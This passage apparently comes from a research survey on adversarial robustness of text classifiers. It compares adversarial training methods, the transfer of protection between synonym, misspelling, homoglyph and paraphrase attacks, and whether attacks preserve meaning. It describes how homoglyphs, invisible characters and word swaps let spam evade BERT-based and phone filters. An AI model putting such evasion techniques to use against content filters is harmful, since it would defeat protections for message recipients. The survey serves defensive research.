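Casper and colleagues expect perturbing the inner layers during training to help against unforeseen attacks because these layers represent concepts more abstractly than the embeddings do. Two attacks may use different words and still mislead the network by activating the same wrong concept. A perturbation inside the network can activate that concept even if nobody knows which words would do so.

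For the injury classifier tested on human-written attacks, they used a large, 24-layer version of DeBERTa and perturbed the third layer. They trained many versions with different limits $\epsilon$, plotted robustness against clean performance, and measured the area under the curve formed by the best versions.

Latent training improved this area by only 1.1% more than embedding-space training did. It was better where clean performance and robustness were most evenly balanced, but not everywhere. In the paper's image experiment, the advantage over ordinary adversarial training was 68%, so latent training seems to have helped much less with text. The human-written attacks were stored texts, so an attacker targeting the new classifier might have done better.

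Latent training needs no examples from an attack, but it needs careful tuning. Casper and colleagues chose the layer to perturb by comparing clean and robust performance across layers. They report that results depend on the layer and that there is no principled way to set the size of the perturbation. A poor choice of perturbation can also reduce robustness. In the image experiment, most versions trained against small pixel changes became less robust to 18 held-out attacks than they were before that training.

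Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, propose a method that uses no perturbations, called PURE. BERT's last layer gives one vector per word, and these vectors usually share a dominant direction. PURE finds this direction $v_1$ for each text and removes it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\, v_1^{\top}.$$

The developer then trains the network as usual with this step built in. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that attackers exploit the dominant direction, and that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots. They report better robustness on eight datasets with similar clean accuracy. Removing more than one direction made clean accuracy fall sharply. Because PURE uses a randomised algorithm to find $v_1$, testers should also check that noise isn't disrupting the attack's search.

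### Is "attack-agnostic" accurate?

All these methods are synonym-agnostic except SemRoDe, which uses the synonyms from its training attack. Calling any of them "attack-agnostic" would be an overstatement, because each depends on an assumption about what attacks do to the classifier.

For embedding-space training, the source threat model is a ball around the original embeddings. An altered text lies inside it if

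$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|e(w'_i) - e(w_i)\|^2} \;\le\; r,$$

where $e(w)$ is the embedding of a word and $r$ is the largest perturbation that training allows. Suppose $r$ is 0.95 and every substitution moves a word's embedding by 0.5. Three substitutions have a combined length of 0.87 and fit inside the ball, but four have a length of 1.00 and don't. With $r$ at 0.20, even one substitution falls outside. An attack can therefore be unforeseen without using any unusual synonyms, simply by changing more words.

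The ball also extends equally far in every direction, although a step from "fantastic" towards "marvelous" preserves the meaning and an equally long step in another direction may not. Enlarging the ball to cover more synonyms also brings in points with different meanings. This may be one reason why accuracy eventually fell as FreeLB++ took more steps. Latent adversarial training has the same problem, and distances in its latent space are even harder to interpret.

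High-temperature training defines no set of altered texts, but the classifier still keeps its answer only if the substitutions don't erase the correct label's lead. PURE depends on the hypothesis that attackers exploit the dominant direction, so an attack that works through other directions would evade it.

The developer also has to choose a perturbation size, temperature or layer, and usually does so by running an attack. That attack may not need to be the one the classifier later faces. Raina and colleagues found that robustness peaked at similar training temperatures for TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and DeepWordBug, so a developer could tune the temperature on one of them and keep the others for the final test.

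## Does the protection extend to attacks that do more than replace words?

A spammer who can't find a synonym that gets past the filter can misspell the word, add other text or rewrite the whole message. Synonym lists cover none of these changes, so all three are unforeseen attacks for a classifier trained only on word substitutions. In the most direct test, two defences based only on synonyms helped about as much against misspellings as against synonyms, but not at all against paraphrases.

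### What each edit does to the tokens

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one vector for each. Common words usually have their own token, while unfamiliar strings are split into pieces. The table shows how one sentence could be split. The splits are illustrative because every tokenizer has its own vocabulary.

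| Edit | Altered sentence | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | claim your free prize today | claim / your / free / prize / today |
| Synonym | claim your free award today | claim / your / free / award / today |
| Misspelling | claim your free prjze today | claim / your / free / pr / j / ze / today |
| Added space | claim your free pr ize today | claim / your / free / pr / ize / today |
| Homoglyph | the same to the eye, with a Cyrillic "е" in "prize" | claim / your / free / pri / z / Cyrillic е / today |
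| Invisible character in "prize" | the same to the eye | the original tokens if the tokenizer deletes the character, otherwise pieces of "prize" |
| Reordering | stored as "ezirp", with control characters that make the screen show "prize" | claim / your / free / e / zi / rp / today |
| Insertion | claim your free prize today best wishes | the original tokens, then best / wishes |
| Paraphrase | you have won, so collect your winnings now | almost all different |

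A synonym usually replaces one familiar token with another. A misspelling replaces the token with fragments that carry little of the word's meaning, and a homoglyph does the same without the reader noticing.

This is a problem for defences that work position by position. Embedding-space training perturbs a text's vectors but keeps their number fixed. When "prize" splits into three tokens, the altered text has two more vectors than the original, so it lies outside the region that training covered, no matter how large that region is. Some word substitutions have the same effect, because a rare synonym can also split into several tokens.

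Older classifiers that look up whole words are even more exposed. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested five such filters, and each caught exactly the same share of spam whether the attack used invisible characters, homoglyphs or reordering. fastText, for example, caught 33.4% under each attack, down from 96.9% without one. This is probably because each edit turns a known word into an unknown one, and these filters can't tell unknown words apart.

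### Training on synonyms alone

Chai and colleagues compared their harmful-content detector with many existing defences, including two, SAFER and FTML, that use only synonyms. FTML trains the embeddings so that synonyms lie close together and other words further apart. The task was to recognise rumours among tweets about news events. The test set had 643 tweets, and they repeated each experiment 20 times. The table shows attack success rates against BERT.

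| Defence | Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | Synonyms (adjusted TextFooler) | Paraphrase (TREPAT) | Several levels (ExplainDrive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| SAFER | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| FTML | 43.9% | 43.8% | 47.3% | 64.5% |
| FAT | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |

SAFER lowered the success of the synonym attack by 11.1 points and that of the misspelling attack by 9.5. FTML lowered them by 14.5 and 13.0 points. Most of the protection against synonyms therefore carried over to misspellings, although neither method prepares the classifier for misspelled words. This may be because both methods make the classifier depend less on any one word, which helps whether the attacker replaces the word or misspells it. SAFER's random copies may also disrupt an attack's search, but FTML makes no such copies and did slightly better.

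Neither defence helped against the paraphrasing attack, which succeeded slightly more often against both than against the undefended BERT. The 3.7-point increase for FTML is hard to explain by chance. A paraphrase can reword a sentence so thoroughly that a synonym list covers almost none of the changes. In one of Chai and colleagues' examples, "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today", which keeps only "I", "to" and "you".

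Even where protection carried over, it was limited. Misspellings still fooled the two defended classifiers on 44% to 47% of the attacked tweets.

FAT, the fast embedding-space method, lowered the synonym attack's success rate by only about a point. Its earlier gains under TextFooler depended on thirty epochs of training, so a shorter training run could explain the difference.

Transfer looked weaker in the opposite direction, when Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on misspellings and tested it with TextFooler. The models and datasets differ, so it is too early to conclude that training on synonyms works better.

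### Training on two edits out of nine

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tests whether protection transfers between more kinds of edit. The study uses 67,010 text messages from 2012 to 2024 and sets aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages for testing. Its attacks use six visible edits and three meant to be invisible. The visible edits affect only the 500 most frequent spam keywords, and those that change spelling alter at most one character per keyword. Links and phone numbers stay intact because the spammer needs them to work.

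For the transfer test, the filter's developers altered 10% of the training spam with two of the nine edits, inserting ordinary letters and inserting invisible characters. They added the altered messages to the training data and held out the other seven edits. For comparison, they trained another BERT on all nine. The table shows the share of altered spam messages that each filter caught.

| Edit | Ordinary training | Trained on two edits | Trained on all nine |
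|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter (in training) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (in training) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Add a space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Delete a letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swap adjacent letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Visible look-alikes, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replace a word (Sub-Word) | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
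| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The paper groups the five held-out visible edits with letter insertion, and puts reordering and homoglyphs in a different class because they work through character encoding. Training on two edits came close to training on all nine against the visible edits, but fell 4.0 points short against reordering and much further against homoglyphs. The paper therefore calls the protection "class-bounded".

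That fairly describes how much spam gets through, but not how much protection carried over. Ordinary BERT already caught at least 94% of the messages with visible edits, so transfer could add little there. On homoglyphs, training on two other edits raised detection by 38.4 points, which is 66% of the gain from training on all nine. The share was also 66% for reordering, but only 50% for added spaces, an edit from the supposedly easy class. By this measure, protection transferred to homoglyphs at least as well as to some of the visible edits, even though homoglyphs lowered ordinary BERT's detection far more.

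The line between the classes is also debatable. One of the two training edits used invisible characters, which work through the encoding of text, as homoglyphs and reordering do. Some of the gain on homoglyphs may therefore come from training on a related edit. Testing a filter trained only on letter insertion would show how much, but the study doesn't include one.

These figures are probably too high because the filters were tested on stored messages rather than new attacks aimed at each filter. For eight of the nine edits, the filter trained on all nine caught at least 98.2% of the altered spam, compared with 97.9% of the original spam. An attack aimed at that filter couldn't have raised its detection rate, since the attacker could always send the original message.

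### What the word-replacement result means

Sub-Word is the only one of the nine edits that resembles a word-substitution attack. It replaces a spam keyword with one of its nearest neighbours in a context-aware word-vector space, which need not be a synonym. The paper groups Sub-Word with the spelling edits, although Sub-Word swaps a whole word and usually leaves the model with familiar tokens.

Training on inserted characters raised detection under Sub-Word from 97.2% to 99.2%. This change is too small to show much about whether character-level training helps against synonyms, especially since the paper describes using only 300 spam messages for the attacks. But word replacements cut the detection rate of one publicly available BERT filter from 94.1% to 52.0%, and that of another from 85.2% to 62.5%. A transfer test starting from one of these weaker filters would be much more informative.

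Homoglyphs still did more harm than word replacement to three spam-filtering apps that people use on their phones. They lowered the share of spam caught by 36 to 48 points, compared with 7 to 17 points for word replacement. In a delivery test, messages with homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact on an iPhone and an Android phone. The control characters needed for reordering did not survive, so a spammer can't easily use that attack by text message.

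### The same edit in a different place

Protection can fail to carry over even when the attacker uses the same kind of edit as in training. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against adversarial strings at the end of a text. Large classifiers also withstood strings placed inside the text, but none reliably withstood strings placed at the start. In the 2025 version of the study, the adversarially trained classifiers are Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion.

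In an IMDB review of average length, the string inside the text was only about 20 words from the end. Even so, small models improved more slowly against it, and some stopped improving. Howe and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model five rounds of adversarial training and the smallest sixty, to keep the total computation similar, so extra rounds do not explain why the large models improved faster.

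The model size needed to handle the moved string depended on the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was large enough for spam detection, but not for the harder task of judging which of two chatbot conversations was more harmless.

The failure against attacks at the start of the text is less certain, because Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed. These attacks take much more computation, since the model has to reprocess the whole text for every string the attacker tries.

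At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double its previous computation. The defender did even worse when the attacker used a different attack or put the string somewhere else.

These results don't fit neatly with the idea that protection is limited by attack class. Attacks with ten tokens at the start and attacks with ten at the end would ordinarily count as the same class, yet the protection didn't carry over reliably from one position to the other. The models may have learned partly to discount strange text near the end.

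Training on word substitutions should be less prone to this failure, because the changed words can appear anywhere in a text. But the large models may have resisted moved strings partly by ignoring them, which loses no information when the original text is still there in full. A classifier that ignores a replaced word loses whatever the original word contributed, so we can't assume that large models have the same advantage against synonyms.

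### Training on several levels at once

A developer can also train on character, word and sentence edits together. Chai and colleagues did this with a detector that combines BERT and four related models. A large language model writes several paraphrases of each post, and every model classifies every version. A small network then weights the predictions, giving less influence to models and versions whose predictions vary a lot. Adversarial training alternates between the classifiers and the weighting network, using separate data for each so that the weights aren't based on predictions for texts the classifiers were trained on.

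Chai and colleagues also removed parts of the detector to see which mattered. The table gives attack success rates on the rumour dataset.

| Version of the detector | Attacks used in training | ExplainDrive (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Without adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| BERT as the only classifier | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| RoBERTa as the only classifier | 14.8% | 26.2% |
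| XLNet as the only classifier | 13.6% | 23.1% |

Adversarial training lowered success by about 3 points for the attacks it used and by 3.6 points for ExplainDrive, the held-out attack. The benefit was small, but it carried over in full. Using all five models instead of BERT alone helped more, especially against ExplainDrive, whose success fell by 17.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the known attacks.

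ExplainDrive is the strongest of the four attacks. It fooled the undefended BERT on 75.0% of tweets, while none of the other three exceeded 58.3%. Some of the gap between known and held-out attacks in the single-model rows would probably remain even if the developers had trained on ExplainDrive, so the gap alone doesn't show that training failed to transfer.

The experiment does not show how much each kind of training attack contributed to the detector's resistance to word substitution. The detector was trained on synonyms, misspellings and paraphrases together, so its resistance to ExplainDrive could come from any of them. Training on each attack separately and testing on the other two would settle the question.

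### Rewriting the text before classifying it

Paraphrasing every post before classifying it can work against many kinds of edit, because the rewrite may remove the edit. A language model asked to rephrase "claim your free prjze today" will probably write "prize" or another ordinary word. This part of Chai and colleagues' defence needs no adversarial training. It cut the highest success rate among the four attacks from 75.0% to 31.9% with BERT as the only classifier, and to 19.7% with five classifiers.

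Chai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how often such a detector is right. Let $\mu$ be the average probability of harm that it assigns to versions of the same post, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $\delta$ the distance between $\mu$ and the decision threshold. If $\mu$ is on the correct side of the threshold and the detector averages its predictions for the post and $N$ paraphrases, then

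$$P(\text{correct}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}.$$

Suppose that a harmful post has an average score of 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. With nine paraphrases, the detector is right at least $1 - 0.09/(10 \times 0.04)$, or 77.5%, of the time. With more paraphrases, this lower bound approaches 100%.

The formula assumes that the predictions are uncorrelated, which is unlikely when the same language model rephrases the same attacked text and the same classifier labels every version. If the correlation between any two predictions is 0.3, the limit in this example can't rise above 32.5%, however many paraphrases the detector uses. The proof also assumes that the attacked text and its paraphrases have the same average prediction as any other text with that meaning. But an attacker picks wording that misleads the classifier, and some of that wording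 may remain in the paraphrases. This could be why paraphrasing attacks still succeeded on 23.3% of tweets with BERT alone.

### The cost in false alarms

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* recommends an ensemble of filters under what it calls the minority rule, which counts a message as spam if even one filter flags it. An attacker therefore has to fool every filter. The best version combines the BERT trained on two edits with fastText and a recurrent network. It caught 88.6% of spam with homoglyphs, compared with 79.7% for that BERT alone. However, the rule also counts a legitimate message as spam if any one filter flags it by mistake, and accuracy on altered spam doesn't measure those errors.

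But a legitimate message now has to satisfy every filter too. The harm depends on how common spam is. If a share $\pi$ of all messages is spam, the share of flagged messages that really are spam is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \pi + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)},$$

where TPR is the share of spam that the filter catches and FPR is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags. The last column below applies this formula to a phone on which 5% of messages are spam.

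| Filter | Unaltered spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 98.9% | 0.30% | 5% |
| BERT trained on all nine edits | 98.7% | 0.82% | 14% |
| Best three-filter ensemble | 99.5% | 2.94% | 36% |
| Seven-filter ensemble | 99.8% | 11.36% | 68% |

With the three-filter ensemble, more than a third of the messages in the spam folder would be legitimate. The seven-filter version has far more false alarms and catches less spam with homoglyphs (85.0%), though it doesn't include the adversarially trained BERT. A single BERT trained directly on homoglyphs does much better, catching 99.5% of that spam and flagging 0.82% of legitimate messages, but the developer has to anticipate the attack.

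For channels that carry one-time passwords and bank alerts, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account, the paper suggests requiring a majority of the filters, or all of them, to agree before blocking a message. This should reduce false alarms, but it gives up the extra protection. The three-filter ensemble caught 48.6% of spam with homoglyphs under majority voting, and 20.6% when all three filters had to agree.

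## Do the test attacks preserve the meaning of the text?

An attack's success rate counts every changed answer as a mistake, even when the word substitutions have also changed the correct label. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, which counts as a mistake even though most readers would agree with the new answer.

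If an attack succeeds on 90% of texts and only 70% of those altered texts keep their original label, the classifier's real failure rate is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The other 27% of texts are wrongly counted as failures, because the word substitutions changed their correct label.

### How many substitutes are synonyms?

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) used WordNet to sort the substitutes for words in AG News items. The WordNet row of the table shows the swaps that PWWS made when it fooled BERT. The other rows show the first 30 candidates from each source for words that TextFooler had replaced.

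| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Another form of the word | Antonym | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.2% | 0% | 90.7% |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 96.4% |
| BERT, word visible | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 93.3% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Chiang and Lee report that 20.2% of WordNet synonyms match the word's sense in the sentence, which is still low. For "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense of "recommend" and "urge" under another, and PWWS may substitute either.

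The last column overstates the problem. WordNet lists only a few synonyms per word, so most of any 30 candidates must fall outside its lists, including some reasonable substitutes. Chiang and Lee describe those outside words as mostly unrelated, but they did not ask people to rate them. A synonym for the wrong sense of a word can also leave the label unchanged. For example, "I highly urge it" is odd English but still a favourable review.

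TextFooler's filters barely improve the mix of substitutes. Of the swaps TextFooler made against BERT, 0.8% were right-sense synonyms and 90.9% fell into the last column, almost the same shares as in the unfiltered candidates. To find out why, Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other substitutes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. The last score is so low because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is.

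Sentence similarity did no better, because replacing words with antonyms lowered the Universal Sentence Encoder's score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Most of the sentence was unchanged either way. Researchers still rely on such scores. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review scientific papers, cites BERTScore similarity above 0.98 as evidence that TextFooler and BERT-Attack largely preserve meaning. But the attacks changed only 8% and 14% of the words, so a high score was likely whatever the substitutes meant.

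### What do readers think?

How well the attacks seem to preserve meaning depends heavily on what human raters are asked. When Jin and colleagues asked whether TextFooler's altered film reviews were similar to the originals, the average score was 0.91 out of 1. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 out of 5, where 3 means "not sure". They argue that people call two passages similar when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs.

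In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people one word swap at a time, with a few words of context, and asked how far they agreed that it preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps got an average rating above "somewhat agree". They counted an altered text as valid only if every swap in it was acceptable. If swaps are independent, a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance (0.24²) of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

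That does not mean 96% of the classifier's mistakes are false. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative and say whether a computer had altered them. DistilBERT had misclassified all the altered reviews. The last column of the table comes from Hauser and colleagues.

| Reviews | People chose the original label | People suspected a computer | Single swaps that people accepted |
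|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 7% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | – |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | – |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 3% |

People gave reviews altered by TextFooler their original label almost as often as they did unaltered reviews, even though they rejected most of the individual word swaps. A review can lose much of its exact meaning and still be clearly negative. When people labelled text altered by BAE and CLARE, they did little better than guessing between two labels, so a large share of those attacks' successes may be false.

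A classifier's mistakes should be judged against the correct label. Preserved meaning is only a proxy for an unchanged label, and a substitution can also change the label while preserving the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" when the classifier's task is to separate modern from early modern English.

### Tightening the limits

Morris and colleagues also built a stricter version of TextFooler. They asked people to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages at different levels of similarity, then set each minimum at the level where people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98, measured with a BERT-based encoder. They also rejected any swap that introduced an error according to LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker. On MR, the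 average meaning rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5.

| Success rate against BERT | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Stricter version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Removing the word limit raised the stricter attack's success rate on MR the most, to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check.

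Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But their stricter attack probably misses many real mistakes. Its limits excluded nearly nine tenths of TextFooler's successes on MR, while the people surveyed by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave 86% of TextFooler's reviews their original label. People would therefore probably have given most of the excluded texts their original label too.

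The stricter attack also tests changes of word form more than synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that 43% of its swaps against BERT on AG News only changed the form of a word, and just 4% were synonyms that fit the word's sense in context. One change of form, from "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", made BERT classify the review as positive. BERT is plainly wrong there, but the error is little evidence of how it handles synonyms. Many changes of form are also ungrammatical, and LanguageTool misses most of them. When Chiang and Lee deliberately introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors into each of 1,039 news items, LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors per item.

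TextFooler compares each version of a text only with the previous one, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues kept TextFooler's thresholds but compared every version with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

### Training on texts whose label has changed

If an attack changes "the food was good" to "the food was bad", adversarial training teaches the classifier that the second sentence is positive. Ordinary training data labels such sentences negative, so the classifier is trained on conflicting labels. If a fifth of the copies of a sentence carry the wrong label, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 80%.

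Results for A2T-MLM, which takes its replacements from BERT, fit this account. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, training on A2T-MLM lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Training on A2T raised it slightly on three and lowered it by 0.1 points on SNLI. Training on A2T-MLM also lowered an MR classifier's accuracy on reviews from another dataset, from 90.6% to 85.3%. Yoo and Qi suspect that the replacements changed the meaning of the text, but they did not have people check the labels. A2T-MLM also lacks A2T's minimum word similarity requirement, so the source of the replacements may not be the only cause.

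Altered texts whose correct label has changed can also make a better classifier look worse. On IMDB, A2T fooled RoBERTa less often than BERT (34.3% against 42.9%), but A2T-MLM fooled it more often (81.5% against 76.6%). Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa more often predicted the new correct label, which counted as an error, and that BERT scored better because it more often kept the old one.

This casts some doubt on the protection that A2T-MLM training gave against BAE. If both attacks often change the correct label, a classifier can improve its score by learning to ignore words that affect the correct label.

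Training on examples from a stricter attack seems to harm clean accuracy less, though the evidence is weak. Morris and colleagues added altered MR sentences to BERT's training data. TextFooler's examples lowered clean accuracy slightly, and those from a stricter version of TextFooler raised it slightly. But they added 7,382 examples from TextFooler and only 825 from the stricter version, so quantity may explain the difference. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

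### Does an attack have to look natural?

Clumsy wording is a different problem from a changed label, because a classifier that gets a clumsy but still negative review wrong has made a mistake. Reviews altered by TextFooler usually kept their label, but most people thought they looked changed by a computer. Reviews altered by BAE aroused less suspicion but often lost their original label.

Whether an attacker could use that mistake depends on the setting. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that phishing and fake news have to convince their readers, so awkward vocabulary can defeat the attacker's purpose even if the text gets past the filter. Morris and colleagues give the opposite example of someone distributing an illegal PDF. The people downloading it know someone has altered the text to avoid detection and don't mind, as long as they can still understand it. Abuse works similarly, since a badly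 worded threat can still frighten its recipient.

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues probably overstates how suspicious ordinary readers would be. Participants were told that a program had altered some of the texts, and they suspected a fifth of the unaltered ones.

Grammar is a poor guide to whether a text looks natural. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%. This weakens the case in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) for treating correct grammar as essential, which is that a grammar checker can easily detect errors. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who attacked a classifier by hand also added grammatical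 errors to 34.7% of texts, compared with 22.4% for the automated attack PSO.

### Checks from 2026

The problem persists. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label texts from five attacks, including its own, that use only the predicted label. The table gives the ranges across these five attacks.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Original label, unaltered texts | Original label, altered texts |
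|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 91.5% | 61–66% |
| AG News | 43 | 89.4% | 73–87% |
| Yelp | 152 | 98.4% | 92–95% |
| IMDB | 215 | 93.3% | 61–92% |

A language model's judgments are questionable here because the substitutions may fool it too. In the same study, the attacks changed a GPT-4o model's answers on 72% of the MR sentences they targeted. But ten volunteers gave similar results, choosing the original label for 63% to 70% of altered MR sentences and 64% to 91% of altered IMDB reviews. On IMDB, they chose the original label at least 87% of the time for four of the five attacks. The attacks thus seem to change labels mainly in short texts, where each word contributes more to the meaning.

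Word changes also kept the meaning less often than other edits in *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text without changing its meaning. Llama-3.3-70B, another language model, rated 74% of the service's word-level changes as keeping the meaning, compared with 100% of its formatting changes.

### Comparing foreseen and unforeseen attacks

False failures can make protection seem to transfer less than it does. In an invented example, a held-out attack succeeds on 90% of texts before adversarial training, but the correct label has changed in a third of those cases, so only 60% of texts are real mistakes. If training prevents a third of the real mistakes and correctly leaves the classifier's other answers alone, the measured success rate falls from 90% to 70%, a reduction of about 22% instead of 33%.

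| Share of all texts | Before training | After training | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| False failures | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Measured success rate | 90% | 70% | 22% |

If the training attack keeps every label and its success rate also falls by a third, protection has transferred in full, but the measured rates make the transfer look incomplete. Multiplying both measured rates by the same share of valid texts would not correct this. False failures make up 33% of the successes before training and 43% afterwards, so people need to label the altered texts from both classifiers.

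A very strict held-out attack can hide a failure to transfer, because raising its similarity limits tends to remove the loosest synonyms first, and training is least likely to have covered those. A2T requires a word similarity of at least 0.8 in training, so a version of TextFooler that requires at least 0.9 would use few words that A2T's rules exclude. It would still be a different attack, but much closer to a foreseen one.

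Strict limits also make any improvement look small in percentage points. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on random substitutions from counter-fitted embeddings, using the attacker's word-similarity limit each time. On AG News, this training cut the attack success rate from 88.8% to 55.6% under the loosest limits and from 7.5% to 4.5% under the strictest. These are drops of 33 and 3 percentage points, but both are reductions of about 40%.

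A2T training did little against TextFooler on MR, probably not because the attack changed the reviews' correct labels. People gave the altered reviews their original label nearly as often as they did with unaltered reviews, so most of the classifier's failures on them are likely to be real errors. The results for BAE and PSO are much less certain, since people often chose a different label for texts altered by those attacks.

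## Why does robustness to one attack fail to carry over to another?

Some failures of transfer are only apparent, because the test attack changed the correct label. Many are real, though, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Training may include too few of the possible substitutions. The classifier may learn to give the right answer for reasons that don't hold in other texts. The numbers the network computes from a text may shift too far when an attacker uses an unfamiliar word. These explanations overlap, but they predict different results when the attacker changes the synonyms, the search method or the number of words.

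### Too few of the possible texts

Jia and colleagues used synonym lists that permit a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. They compared data augmentation, which added four random versions of each training text, with training on interval bounds, which cover every permitted version. They repeated the comparison on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence. The table shows accuracy under a genetic attack.

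| Data and network | Ordinary training | Four random versions | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% | 35.2% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 40.5% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% | 70.8% | 73.7% |

Augmentation gave 41% of the improvement that interval bounds gave on IMDB, but 81% and 91% on SNLI. This fits the coverage explanation, since SNLI's sentences are shorter and have far fewer word-substituted versions for augmentation to miss.

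The IMDB errors also fit this explanation. Against a classifier trained on the bounds, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Against the augmented classifier, it could still succeed by changing many words at once. Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 random versions of each review, but even 64 include almost none of the possible combinations of many changed words.

The attacker in these tests used only words from the defender's lists, so more training examples could in principle have prevented every error. More examples can't help with a word outside the lists, such as "wondrous" in the earlier example, whose low score could have arisen by chance.

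An experiment by Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, shows how much scores on stored adversarial texts depend on chance. They attacked a BERT classifier on IMDB with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 3.5%, and stored the altered texts. They then trained BERT twice more on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new classifiers got 76.6% and 76.2% of the stored texts right, but fresh attacks cut their accuracy to 1.6% and 2.5%. Each training run had produced different weak points. Training on texts that fooled one classifier therefore partly corrects mistakes that the next classifier wouldn't have made anyway. Retraining alone could also account for most of a high score on stored texts, such as the 94% for BERT trained with A2T.

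Si and colleagues tried to cover more of the space by blending texts. Their method, which Li and colleagues' benchmark calls MixADA, trains on a weighted average of the vectors that BERT computes for two training texts, and averages their labels with the same weights. A blend of 70% of a positive review and 30% of a negative one is labeled 70% positive. For RoBERTa on IMDB, adding TextFooler's altered texts to the training data raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.4% to 12.5%, and combining this with blending raised it to about 50%.

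This supports the coverage explanation less than it seems to, because blending ordinary reviews, without any altered texts, gave 21% to 22%, more than adding altered texts did. A point between two different reviews doesn't correspond to any synonym substitution, so blending may help for another reason, such as making predictions change more gradually. The gains for BERT were much smaller, and MixADA did no better than plain augmentation in the later benchmark.

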